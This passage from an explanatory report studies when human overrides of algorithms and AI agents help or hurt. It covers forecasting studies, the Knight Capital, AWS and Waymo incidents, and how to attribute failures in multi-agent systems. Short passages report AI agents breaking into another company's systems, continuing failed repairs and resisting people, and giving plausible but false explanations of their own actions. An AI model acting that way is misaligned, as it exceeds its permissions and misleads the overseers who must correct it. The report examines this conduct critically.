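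However, accuracy is the wrong measure if some errors are worse than others. The next table uses the original agent and the original reviewer, who leaves 10 of the agent's errors uncorrected and adds 95 of her own.

| Cost of each agent error left standing | Cost of each right decision spoiled | Total cost without review | Total cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 105 |
| 5 | 1 | 250 | 145 |
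| 1 | 5 | 50 | 485 |

Her review is worthwhile if an agent's error does more than about 2.4 times (95/40) as much harm as a spoiled decision. This could easily be true when the agent approves payments, because an error may send money to a fraudster, while a wrong override only delays payment to an honest supplier. The review also takes time. In the second row, it saves 105 units over 1,000 decisions, so it is no longer worthwhile if the time spent checking each decision is worth more than about 0.1 units.

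The school bus is a more extreme case. Suppose that passing a bus while it is loading children is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. The car should drive on only if the chance that the signals are active is below about one in a thousand. If the car puts that chance at 50%, and a human assistant answers such questions correctly 99% of the time, a "No" reduces it to 1%, which is still ten times too high. A second, independent "No" would reduce it to about one in ten thousand. When one error is so much worse than the other, a very reliable person's answer alone is enough to stop the car but not to release it.

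### When overrides have improved results

Researchers can rarely count how many decisions overrides corrected or spoiled in a real company, because they don't know what would have happened without the override. Sales forecasts are an exception, because a company can keep both the computer's forecast and the adjusted one and later compare them with what customers bought.

*Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined human adjustments using more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. On average, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often did harm. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which more often went in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues took this as a sign of optimism.

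The size of an adjustment probably matters because planners had different reasons for large and small ones. A planner who halves a forecast usually knows something specific, such as that a big customer has left, while one who adds 3% may just feel that the figure looks low. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output slightly. Allowing small changes may therefore win acceptance for the algorithm but make the forecasts less accurate.

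*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool that chose which products to stock. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that past sales are a poor guide to a new product, so a merchant's knowledge of the market adds more there than it does for an old product, where the data already contain most of what the merchant knows.

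*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of experiments, reports a similar result. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments and expressed differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
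| The same, when the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, when people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |

AI usually helped people, but people with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except when the people were better at the task than the AI. Someone who is better at the task is presumably also better at recognising which recommendations to reject. Combinations of people and AI fell short in making decisions but did better at creating content. Most of the experiments gave people a short task in an artificial setting, and all of them predate the models that companies now use.

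Newer trials with doctors have not overturned this. *AI Consilium* summarises three randomised trials of doctors using language models. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis. In the second, on patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. In the third, published in 2026, two ways of working with AI both improved diagnosis over conventional resources. The second and third trials also tested the model alone, and neither showed that doctors using the model automatically do better than the model alone.

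Research on judges suggests that an average can hide large differences between people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in court, cites an experiment in which judges followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed better at picking out what was relevant in the additional information they had. The sample is small, but if the finding holds, a company would gain more from learning whose overrides help than from setting one override rate for everyone.

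*Better Together?* (2025) is more encouraging about letting people depart from the algorithm. This field experiment randomised access to an algorithmic tool for child protection workers. The tool improved decisions even though the workers did not follow it mechanically, and it was particularly effective in complex and ambiguous cases. The researchers suggest that it may have reduced the mental effort of sorting through information. But the experiment compared workers with the tool to workers without it, so it does not show that the workers' departures from the algorithm were better than its predictions.

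Together, these studies suggest fairly consistently that overriding a single algorithm tends to help when the person knows something specific that the algorithm's data do not contain, or is better at the task than the algorithm. Overrides tend to do harm when the person has the same information as the algorithm and a vague feeling that the answer looks wrong. Company staff with a good agent will often be in this position, but a manager who knows about the jammed loading door in the warehouse would have information the agent lacks.

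When agents work in a group, an override can also affect decisions that the person never looked at. The careful reviewer who corrects 20 errors and spoils 10 right decisions makes 30 overrides for a net gain of 10 right decisions. If one override in three also causes another agent to make a wrong decision, those 10 new errors cancel the gain. No field study has measured how often overrides cause such errors.

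The experiment by Parakh and Feigh is one of the few in which people could override more than one adviser. One adviser handled defence and the other attack, and both gave imperfect advice, so participants could score higher by overriding them at the right moments. Scores depended most on defence, where sending aircraft late and gradually worked better than the adviser's recommendation to send several together as soon as the enemy arrived. But after a bad game, many participants left their defence unchanged and instead overrode the attack adviser by delaying their attack, which had less effect on the result.

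The players learned their final score only after up to seven rounds of decisions, so they had little chance to see which decision had lost them the game. With 26 participants and several games from each, the statistical tests probably overstate how certain the pattern is. The better defence was only associated with higher scores, so the experiment doesn't prove that switching to it would have helped every player. Still, it suggests that a person can be right that the agents need correcting but correct the wrong one, a mistake that studies of a single algorithm can't reveal.

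## Why can human intervention lengthen recovery?

A person who corrects the wrong agent loses time as well as accuracy, because the real fault keeps doing damage while she works elsewhere. Recovery from a failure has five stages. Staff have to notice the failure, diagnose it, contain it so that the damage stops growing, repair the cause, and return the system to normal operation. An intervention can add time to any of them, as in these examples from the warehouse:

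| Stage | How the manager could add time |
|---|---|
| Noticing | She sends extra pickers whenever orders fall behind, so output looks normal and nobody finds the jammed door |
| Diagnosing | She changes the instructions of two agents at once and can't tell which change had an effect |
| Containing | She looks for the cause while the agents keep sending trolleys into a blocked aisle |
| Repairing | She restores last week's settings, which no longer match where the goods are |
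| Returning to normal | She restarts all the agents together, and three hours of postponed tasks arrive at once |

The stages often overlap, and a delay can do far more damage in one stage than in another. Damage usually grows fastest before containment, so a team that contains a failure in two minutes can spend a day on the diagnosis without much further damage. A longer recovery can therefore be the better one. For example, stopping every agent might add an hour to the recovery but prevent most of the damage.

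The evidence comes from a stockbroker's trading software, a cloud computing company's automated controllers and a fleet of driverless taxis. The taxis most resemble a group of AI agents, because each car drives itself and can block the others.

### A rollback that spread the fault

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital made 45 minutes of unwanted trades that cost it more than $460 million. One of its attempts to repair the fault made it worse. The main public account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), in which the SEC, the American stock market regulator, set out how Knight had broken its rules. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

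The fault lay in an order router, a program on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace the old function, so that customers could take part in a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the flag, a marker on an order, that had once started Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth.

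When trading began, the seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders after the customers had all the shares they wanted. By the end, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight had a chance to notice the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who did might have found the wording reassuring, since Power Peg was supposed to be off. Nobody used the emails to diagnose the problem after the market opened.

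Senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in one account when the market opened. But the account also collected trades from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate.

While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so the flag now started it there too. If the flagged orders were spread evenly across the eight servers, the share that set off the fault rose from one in eight to all. The SEC does not say when staff removed the code or how much of the loss this caused.

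In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, a Kitchen Soap blog post about the order, the engineer John Allspaw argues that removing the new software was an unsurprising thing to try. Engineers who see trouble just after installing new software often go back to the last version that worked. Undoing a recent change is usually among the safer corrections, but here it didn't restore the earlier situation, because the old version was harmless only while no orders carried the flag, and now they did.

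Allspaw also warns against treating the order as an explanation of the accident. It lists broken rules, but it doesn't record why the staff thought removing the code would help, how they communicated, or what they got right. Whether the removal was an override error depends on such details, because the staff may have had no quick way to find out that the old function was still there.

Knight's failure to contain the fault is easier to criticise. The router stayed connected to the market while staff looked for the cause, and the firm lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of trading. Disconnecting the router would have interrupted normal business, since it usually handled about 1% or more of all American trading in listed shares. But the account had a limit of $2 million, and Knight ended up with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares. A rule to disconnect first and diagnose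 afterwards would probably have saved most of the money. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### The outage that continued after the first repair

A correct repair can also release so much postponed work that it causes another failure. On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, disrupted many online services for more than fourteen hours. In its own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*, Amazon does not say that its engineers made the outage worse. The controllers that started it were conventional automation, not AI agents.

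| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | Two controllers collide, and the addresses of the DynamoDB database disappear |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the outage to the missing addresses |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the addresses, and a second system becomes overloaded |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin selective restarts |
| 5:28 a.m. | The overloaded system has recovered, but a backlog of network settings remains |
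| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic failover |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch the failover back on |
| 2:20 p.m. | The outage ends for most services |

DynamoDB's addresses were in the DNS, the directory computers use to look up where to send requests. One program regularly wrote a new plan for these addresses, and three identical controllers applied the plans. A controller checked that its plan was newer than the current one, but only once, before it started. That night one controller was unusually slow. While it worked, a second controller applied a much newer plan and began deleting outdated ones. The slow controller then replaced the newer plan with its old one, and the second controller deleted that plan because of its age. That deletion removed every address for the database in that region and left the records in a state that only people could repair.

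Restoring the addresses fixed the database but not the system that manages Amazon's physical servers. That system holds a lease on each server, a temporary claim that it must keep renewing, and the renewals depend on the database. Many leases had expired during the outage. When the database came back, the system tried to re-establish them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing. Each failed attempt added another to the queue, and the system entered what Amazon calls congestive collapse.

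An invented example shows why the queue could not clear by itself. Suppose the system can process 100 leases a minute, each attempt expires after five minutes, and 10,000 servers need a lease at once. The first 500 succeed, but by then the remaining 9,500 attempts have expired. If expired attempts take as long to process as valid ones, the system stays busy but makes no further progress. If engineers empty the queue and admit 500 servers at a time, all 10,000 have a lease after 100 minutes. Amazon's engineers did something similar at 4:14, when they cleared the queues with the restarts and kept them short by limiting new requests.

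The restarts came 109 minutes after the database recovered, and the leases were restored 74 minutes after that. Amazon says it had no established procedure for this situation, and that engineers took care not to cause further problems and tried several other measures first. It doesn't say what those measures were or how much of the 109 minutes was spent on diagnosis. A rehearsed procedure would probably have shortened the delay, and Amazon has said it will build tests of this recovery process. Without such a procedure, caution was sensible, and Amazon's account doesn't show that acting faster would have been better given what the engineers knew.

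The backlog of network settings then led to a third problem. New virtual machines, the rented computers on which customers run their software, started before their network connections were ready. An automatic health check therefore marked some working equipment as faulty, removed it from service, and put it back when the next check succeeded. The alternating results overloaded the health checks and triggered the failover, which took still more equipment out of service. Amazon's monitoring had detected the problem at 6:52, and a human override that switched off the failover at 9:36 resolved the connection errors. The override also left the equipment without that automatic protection for four and a half hours, so a real fault during that time might have needed a human response.

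Recovery was slow partly because the engineers had limited new requests. Customers who received the error "request limit exceeded" after 5:28 got it because of these protective limits, not the original fault. The engineers began to relax the limits at 11:23, and machine launches and related requests had fully recovered by 1:50 p.m. Lifting the limits earlier would have helped those customers sooner but might have caused another overload.

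### Too many questions for too few people

People can lengthen a recovery without making any wrong decisions if too many decisions have to pass through them. This happened to the driverless taxi company Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights.

Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

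Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, who can each answer 60 requests an hour, or 1,200 in total. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, 800 in total, and waits are short. In a blackout each car sends six an hour, 4,800 in total, which is 3,600 more than the assistants can answer. The backlog grows by 60 requests a minute, so after ten minutes about 600 are waiting, and a new request has to wait about half an hour.

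This simple calculation slightly exaggerates the speed, because a car that is already waiting at a junction doesn't reach another dark traffic light. With N cars, λ requests per hour from each moving car, and a capacity of μ answers per hour, the number waiting, W, changes at the rate

dW/dt = λ(N − W) − μ

About 380 cars would then be waiting after ten minutes. Because the fleet is finite, the queue would level off at N − μ/λ = 800 − 1,200/6 = 600 cars, and the wait at half an hour. Three-quarters of the cars would then be standing still. Once the lights come back and each moving car again sends one request an hour, the assistants would need about 55 minutes to clear the backlog, unless the waiting cars can withdraw their requests.

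| Change during the blackout | Cars waiting once the queue is stable | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 30 minutes |
| Twice as many assistants | 400 | 10 minutes |
| Half as many requests per moving car | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 1.5 requests per moving car per hour | Almost none on average | Short, apart from random peaks |

The invented ratio of one assistant to 40 cars is close to Waymo's. Waymo (2026) said that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. The request rates are harder to check. Seven driverless vehicle companies answered questions from Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often its remote assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

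Waymo was also slow to publish how many cars had stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative refused in January to give the state regulator a figure, citing trade secrets. In a later filing, Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo told the regulator that the car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of these stops and that staff had to retrieve the rest. A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the blackout area, so some must have stopped more than once, though some reports treat the total as a number of cars.

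The order in which assistants answer requests affects recovery time, as does the number of assistants. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith observes that some robotaxis were blocking others and speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than understaffing alone. If the car at the front of a line sends its request last, an assistant who answers requests in order of arrival will first try to help the cars behind it, which can't move until it does. Waymo has since set up a system for ranking problems by priority, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

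The surge also delayed the people trying to contain the failure. The city's emergency department made 31 calls to a Waymo hotline, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA reports that stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself and reached them almost at once. In the meantime, moving some of the cars took city staff away from emergencies.

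Waymo could have reduced the number of requests by taking cars off the road earlier. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., after the problem had built up. At a city hearing in March, its staff said they had wanted to get passengers to their destinations and that the power company's repair estimates had been too optimistic. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, because the cars' software determined how many requests reached Waymo's staff.

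More staff would not have solved every part of the problem, because a failure is no longer easy to contain once it blocks its own repair. When several robotaxis stalled after fireworks on 4 July 2026, tow trucks took hours to reach them through the same traffic jam, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*.

Waymo now seems to act earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that the company stopped its San Francisco service before a storm in November 2026, after several cars had stalled in heavy rain the week before. After the blackout, Waymo also began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross junctions with unlit traffic lights with fewer checks. This shortens the queue, but Waymo has not published figures showing whether the human checks it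 removed had been catching mistakes.

### Should AI agents respond to outages first?

If people are the bottleneck, one remedy is to let AI agents deal with failures first and call a person only when the agents can't resolve them. Software engineers usually take turns being on call to respond to alarms at any hour. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) proposes that agents take over most of this work. They would sort the alarms, investigate, and either repair the fault or propose a repair. They would alert an engineer only to new kinds of problem, and would include the evidence they had gathered.

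Tane mainly argues that companies have designed their alarms around limited human attention. They set thresholds high to avoid waking engineers too often, so they miss small early signs. Agents could follow up thousands of weak signals, such as a queue slightly longer than usual for a Tuesday. He adds that agents now write so much software that companies can work only as fast as people can find out what broke. Tane is building a company based on this idea, so he has an interest in its success.

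Some companies already use agents for part of their on-call work. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes a night when about 44 software tests weren't running. Claude, the company's AI model, traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning, which saved the engineer an hour-long investigation. Anthropic chose to report this one success of its own product. Google's *AI in SRE* also describes agents for complex on-call work, but puts strict rules for governing them first.

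A day after Tane's post, Hochstein (2026) predicted in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* how such an arrangement could fail. He accepts that agents will repair many faults, but to do so they need permission to change a running system without asking anyone. He expects that they will one day meet a complex failure they can't handle, try to repair it anyway, and make it worse. People will join only after several failed repairs, and they will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. He can even imagine people fighting agents that are still trying to help.

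Hochstein expects this because a controller has to be complex to handle many situations, and a complex controller is hard for people to predict. He cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, pursuing their goals by means no reasonable colleague would have used. The incident shows that agents can surprise the people responsible for them, but not how often agents that repair software will do so. Hochstein gives no example of the kind of outage he predicts.

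Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise a problem it can't solve. Tane's plan depends on the agent calling for help at that point, while Hochstein expects it to keep trying. Tane suggests a two-week trial in which an agent with read-only access investigates a company's noisiest alarm, and engineers count how often they reach a conclusion it missed. This would safely test whether the agent can diagnose routine faults, but it would provide almost no evidence about repairs in rare and complicated failures, which are what worry Hochstein.

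Even if Hochstein is right, agents could still shorten recovery on average. Suppose a company has 100 failures a year and its engineers need an hour to fix each one. Agents fix 98 of them in ten minutes each, saving 4,900 minutes, but prolong the other two. The company would lose time overall only if agents added more than about 41 hours to each of those two. But if a minute of a rare failure costs 100 times as much as a minute of a routine one, an extra 25 minutes in each would cancel the savings. The case for agents is much stronger at a company whose worst outage is an inconvenience than at one that could lose $10 million a minute.

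The engineers might also be slower than before to fix those two failures, because they would no longer practise on the 98 routine ones. Bainbridge thought operators acquired and kept their knowledge of a process through such practice. If the agents are still making changes when the engineers arrive, the engineers should probably first withdraw the agents' permission to act, so that the system stops changing while they study it. Amazon's engineers did much the same when they switched off the failover. Withdrawing permission is riskier when an agent is halfway through a repair, because it may leave the system in a condition that neither the old software nor the new was built to run in.

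## Why is the cause of a failure harder to find after people have intervened?

After a recovery, someone has to work out what went wrong so that the company can prevent it from happening again. Engineers call this root-cause analysis. It is already difficult when agents have worked alone, and it is harder once a person has stepped in, because the log doesn't show what would have happened without the intervention.

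### An error at step 4 and an override at step 6

Suppose 40 garden hoses have to be on a van that leaves at four o'clock, and the afternoon goes like this:

| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A garden centre orders 40 hoses for the four o'clock van |
| 2 | The routing agent reserves a loading door |
| 3 | Workers move the hoses to aisle 2, as the stock agent has asked |
| 4 | The stock agent wrongly records the hoses in aisle 12 |
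| 5 | The staffing agent assigns a worker to check the day's shelf changes |
| 6 | The day manager overrides the staffing agent and sends that worker to the loading doors |
| 7 | The routing agent sends pickers to aisle 12 |
| 8 | The pickers find an empty shelf and start searching |
| 9 | The van leaves without the hoses |

The agent made a mistake, and the manager removed the worker who might have found it. To decide what either act contributed, an investigator has to compare the real afternoon with three that never happened: one without the error, one without the override, and one without either. An act was necessary for the failure if the hoses would have made the van without it. It was sufficient if it would have caused the failure without the other act. If the hoses make the van when neither act occurs, there are four possibilities:

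| Without the error, with the override | With the error, without the override | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hoses make the van | Hoses make the van | Both acts were necessary, and neither was sufficient |
| Hoses make the van | Hoses miss the van | The error was necessary and sufficient, and the override made no difference |
| Hoses miss the van | Hoses make the van | The override was necessary and sufficient, and the error made no difference |
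| Hoses miss the van | Hoses miss the van | Each act was sufficient, so neither was necessary |

The last possibility can mislead an investigator who removes one act at a time, because each act will seem harmless. In this example, both acts were probably necessary for the failure, provided the worker would have found the hoses in time. Even then, the manager may not have made an override error. If she had no reason to doubt the shelf records and the doors were short of staff, sending the worker to the doors could have been her best option.

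Replaying the afternoon once in a simulation may not show whether the override mattered, because language-model agents usually generate their words partly at random and can act differently in the same situation. Suppose engineers keep the agent's error and run the simulation 100 times with the override and 100 times without it. The hoses miss the van 90 times with the override and 30 times without. A single replay without the override would have had a 30% chance of failing, and that failure would wrongly suggest that the override didn't matter.

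The 200 runs show that the override tripled the risk of failure. If the override never prevents a failure, then (90 − 30)/90, or two-thirds, of the failures that happened with it would not have happened without it. The runs still can't show whether the failure on the real afternoon was one of those.

Replays are less reliable when agents adapt. Each agent has to start with the memory and language model version it had at step 6. If the staffing agent has since learned that this manager often cancels checks, it may schedule them earlier, and the replay then tests a different system. People adapt too. If the manager had left this worker on the job, she might have taken another worker off a different job a minute later, so "without the override" could mean more than one thing.

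### What an intervention does to the evidence

An override changes the situation that investigators later want to study. The shelf check never happened, so there is no record of whether the worker would have reached aisle 12 in time. A repair can also remove a clue. At Knight Capital, only one of eight servers had the fault until staff removed the new code from the other seven, which gave them the fault too.

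Restarting the agents can destroy more evidence. A language-model agent typically keeps its recent instructions, observations and plans in a working text, which a restart may clear. If the manager restarts the stock agent, she may erase the only record of why it logged the wrong aisle. Staff often have to stop the damage before they investigate, but they can preserve much of the evidence if the system saves a copy of each agent's working text before a restart.

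The reasons for an intervention are especially easy to lose. A log might record that the day manager reassigned one worker at 2:31, but not the phone call from a driver who was arriving early, what the manager's screen showed about the shelf check, or her plan to send the worker back at three. By the time anyone asks why she intervened, she knows that the hoses missed the van, and she may sincerely remember doubts she didn't have.

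### Sorting failures into types

Most research on failed groups of agents covers agents that worked without people, so it shows how hard it is to find the cause of a failure when no one has intervened. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) closely analyzed 150 runs with the help of human experts to develop MAST, a widely used taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure. A language model then used MAST to label 1,642 runs from seven frameworks for building groups of agents.

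| Category | Share of failures | A possible example from the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | The staffing agent has no rule for when a job is finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | The routing agent ignores the stock agent's latest update |
| Task verification | 23.5% | No agent checks the van's load against the order |

The shares depend on which failures researchers collect. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, a 2026 taxonomy based partly on problems recorded on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that 63% of the GitHub cases belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. The broad categories seem more dependable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and found that researchers working separately had arrived at overlapping categories.

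Investigators can classify a failure without knowing its cause. For example, nobody checked the shelf record, so an investigator could reasonably classify the missing hoses as a verification failure and still not know whether the error or the override caused them to be missing.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether language models can find the cause of a particular failure. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs. Human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error in each run. An error was decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if a run had several, the earliest counted.

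This definition favours early mistakes because it allows later actions to become correct too once an earlier one is corrected. If we applied it literally to the warehouse, we would blame the stock agent even if the override alone had caused the failure, because correcting step 4 would also correct every step after it.

Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure about 15–30% of the cases. In a separate set of runs, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) found that three trained annotators all chose the same point of failure 73.9% of the time. So the point of failure is often debatable even when no person has intervened.

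Zhang and colleagues' best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and their best for naming the step, 14.2%. Random guesses, averaged in the same way, would score about 21% and 12%. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the methods almost never found the right step.

Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects, and asks a language model to choose the decisive error. This method found the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs. The same model found it in 17.9% when simply given the whole log, so most of the improvement came from the method rather than a newer model.

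Two other methods, *FALAT* (2026) and *ReCast* (2026), show how much the result depends on which runs are used. ReCast's figures here come from TraceElephant, another collection of failed runs.

| Method | Runs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all runs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| *FALAT* | Who&When, groups assembled by an algorithm | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| *FALAT* | Who&When, a group designed by people | 73.0% | 29.1% |
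| *ReCast* | TraceElephant, groups assembled by an algorithm | Not given | 35.7% |
| *ReCast* | TraceElephant, a group designed by people | Not given | 27.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The last result is much higher, probably because researchers planted the errors in Who&When Pro at known locations, while a natural failure may develop from several small mistakes. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out this benchmark's single-agent runs because existing methods solved nearly all of them. A company investigating a real failure in a group of agents can expect results closer to the lower figures.

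Even a correct answer may rest on poor reasoning. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that one model named the right agent in 59.8% of runs by the group of agents that people designed, but found the right step in only 6.9%. An engineer who relied on it would often repair the right agent at the wrong step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method may also score well just by learning where in a log the labelled errors usually occur.

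Most of these methods work from a recorded log. Others run the agents again. Deng and colleagues describe some that replay a run with one step corrected and others that compare repeated runs. These methods come closer to the comparisons needed for the hose delivery, but they would still need a way to simulate the manager and the workers, which a benchmark of agents working alone doesn't provide.

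### Errors that didn't cause the failure

Finding an error in a log is weak evidence that the error caused the failure, because successful runs contain errors too. Pitre, Hou and colleagues analysed 3,211 failed debates, in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds, for their taxonomy *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026). Agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of these debates, and 83.4% had problems in how the group reached agreement. But when a model labelled 500 successful debates without being told the outcome, 91.2% of those also contained at least one error.

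| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Premature agreement | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong view of the problem that persisted | 8% | 60% |

An investigator would have learned almost nothing about why the debate failed from finding a reasoning error, and much more from finding a wrong view that persisted. The high rate of recovery failures is less informative than it looks, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has by definition not recovered. The agents only debated questions, so the percentages may not apply to agents that share a database and move goods.

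The same comparison would help with overrides. The manager's decision looks suspicious because a failure followed it, but the company should also count how often managers cancel shelf checks on days when every van leaves full. If they cancel as often on those days, cancelling the check is probably not the usual cause of the failures.

### What people can recover from the logs

The biologists Passi and Singh visited caught the single-fly shortcut by reviewing their agent's procedure rather than its result. Their lead researcher also described an error that is harder to see. One programming language numbers items from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program runs without errors, and the graph still looks plausible.

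*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that when groups of agents fail, they often produce a plausible but unusable answer and no error message. It also found that language models used as judges can disagree about the same failure. One reason is that a judge may count a run as a success because the correct answer appears somewhere in the record, even if the agents didn't use it.

Reviewers can find out what an agent did more easily than why it did it. According to Passi and Singh, users often can't tell from the available information why an agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy, or why a group treated one agent's answer as authoritative. The relevant records are scattered across plans, tool calls, memory and other parts of the system. The agent's later explanation is a poor substitute for these records because it can be coherent but incomplete or false.

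Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, tried to turn recorded failures into test questions about what one agent should have understood about another. Only 39 of 242 records met all four of their criteria, one of which was that the record contain enough evidence to identify a better action. Many records were excluded for other reasons, so the result doesn't measure how often evidence was missing. But judging an override also requires identifying a better action, and the record of a failure may not contain enough evidence to do that.

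The biologists set the conditions for each task in advance and could run it again, which most companies can't do. A reviewer at a warehouse can't rerun an afternoon under the same conditions, and also has to work out the manager's reasons, which may never have been logged.

### Does a failure have a single root cause?

David Woods, Sidney Dekker and other safety researchers object to searching for a single root cause. They argue that accidents in complex systems usually require several conditions that do harm only in combination, and that the "root" is just the point where investigators stop asking questions. *Behind Human Error*, which both men helped write, treats "human error" as a label that people apply once they know the outcome, and one that should start an inquiry into why the action made sense at the time.

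The cause is especially hard to find after people have intervened in a coordination failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that every component may work as designed in such a failure. An investigator looking for a broken part may then find nothing, or may blame a part that only looks unusual.

In the warehouse, investigators with the same facts can name different culprits, depending on where they stop tracing causes. An investigator who uses Zhang and colleagues' rule of choosing the earliest decisive error will name the stock agent, while one who chooses the last act that could have prevented the failure will name the manager. An investigator who continues further may name the designer who let the stock agent change shelf records without confirmation, or the executive who made shelf checks so easy to cancel.

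The main reply is that companies and courts need causal claims. Engineers who choose a repair are claiming that it would make the failure less likely, and a court deciding liability must ask what difference someone's act made. Even imperfect diagnoses can be useful. Cemri and colleagues report gains of 9.4% to 15.6% from repairs. When Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses to improve agents' instructions, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when they ran the same process without the diagnoses. Neither result depends on each failure having only one cause.

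The objection therefore applies more to naming a single culprit than to asking what would have changed the outcome. Pitre and colleagues allow several labels for each failure and advise against treating any of them as the one true cause. An investigator could do the same for the hoses and estimate how much each change would have reduced the risk. Suppose the risk was 90%, and leaving the worker on the shelf check would have cut it to 30%, while a barcode scan at step 4 would have cut it to 5%. The two reductions add up to more than 90 percentage points because either change alone would have prevented many of the same failures. The company can choose the cheaper or more effective repair without deciding which cause was the real one.

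### The minimum record of an override

These estimates depend on knowing what the manager did and what she had in front of her. A useful record of an override needs at least five items:

| Item | Possible entry for step 6 | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Day manager, in charge of staffing until 3 p.m. | To find the right person and check whether someone else gave a conflicting instruction |
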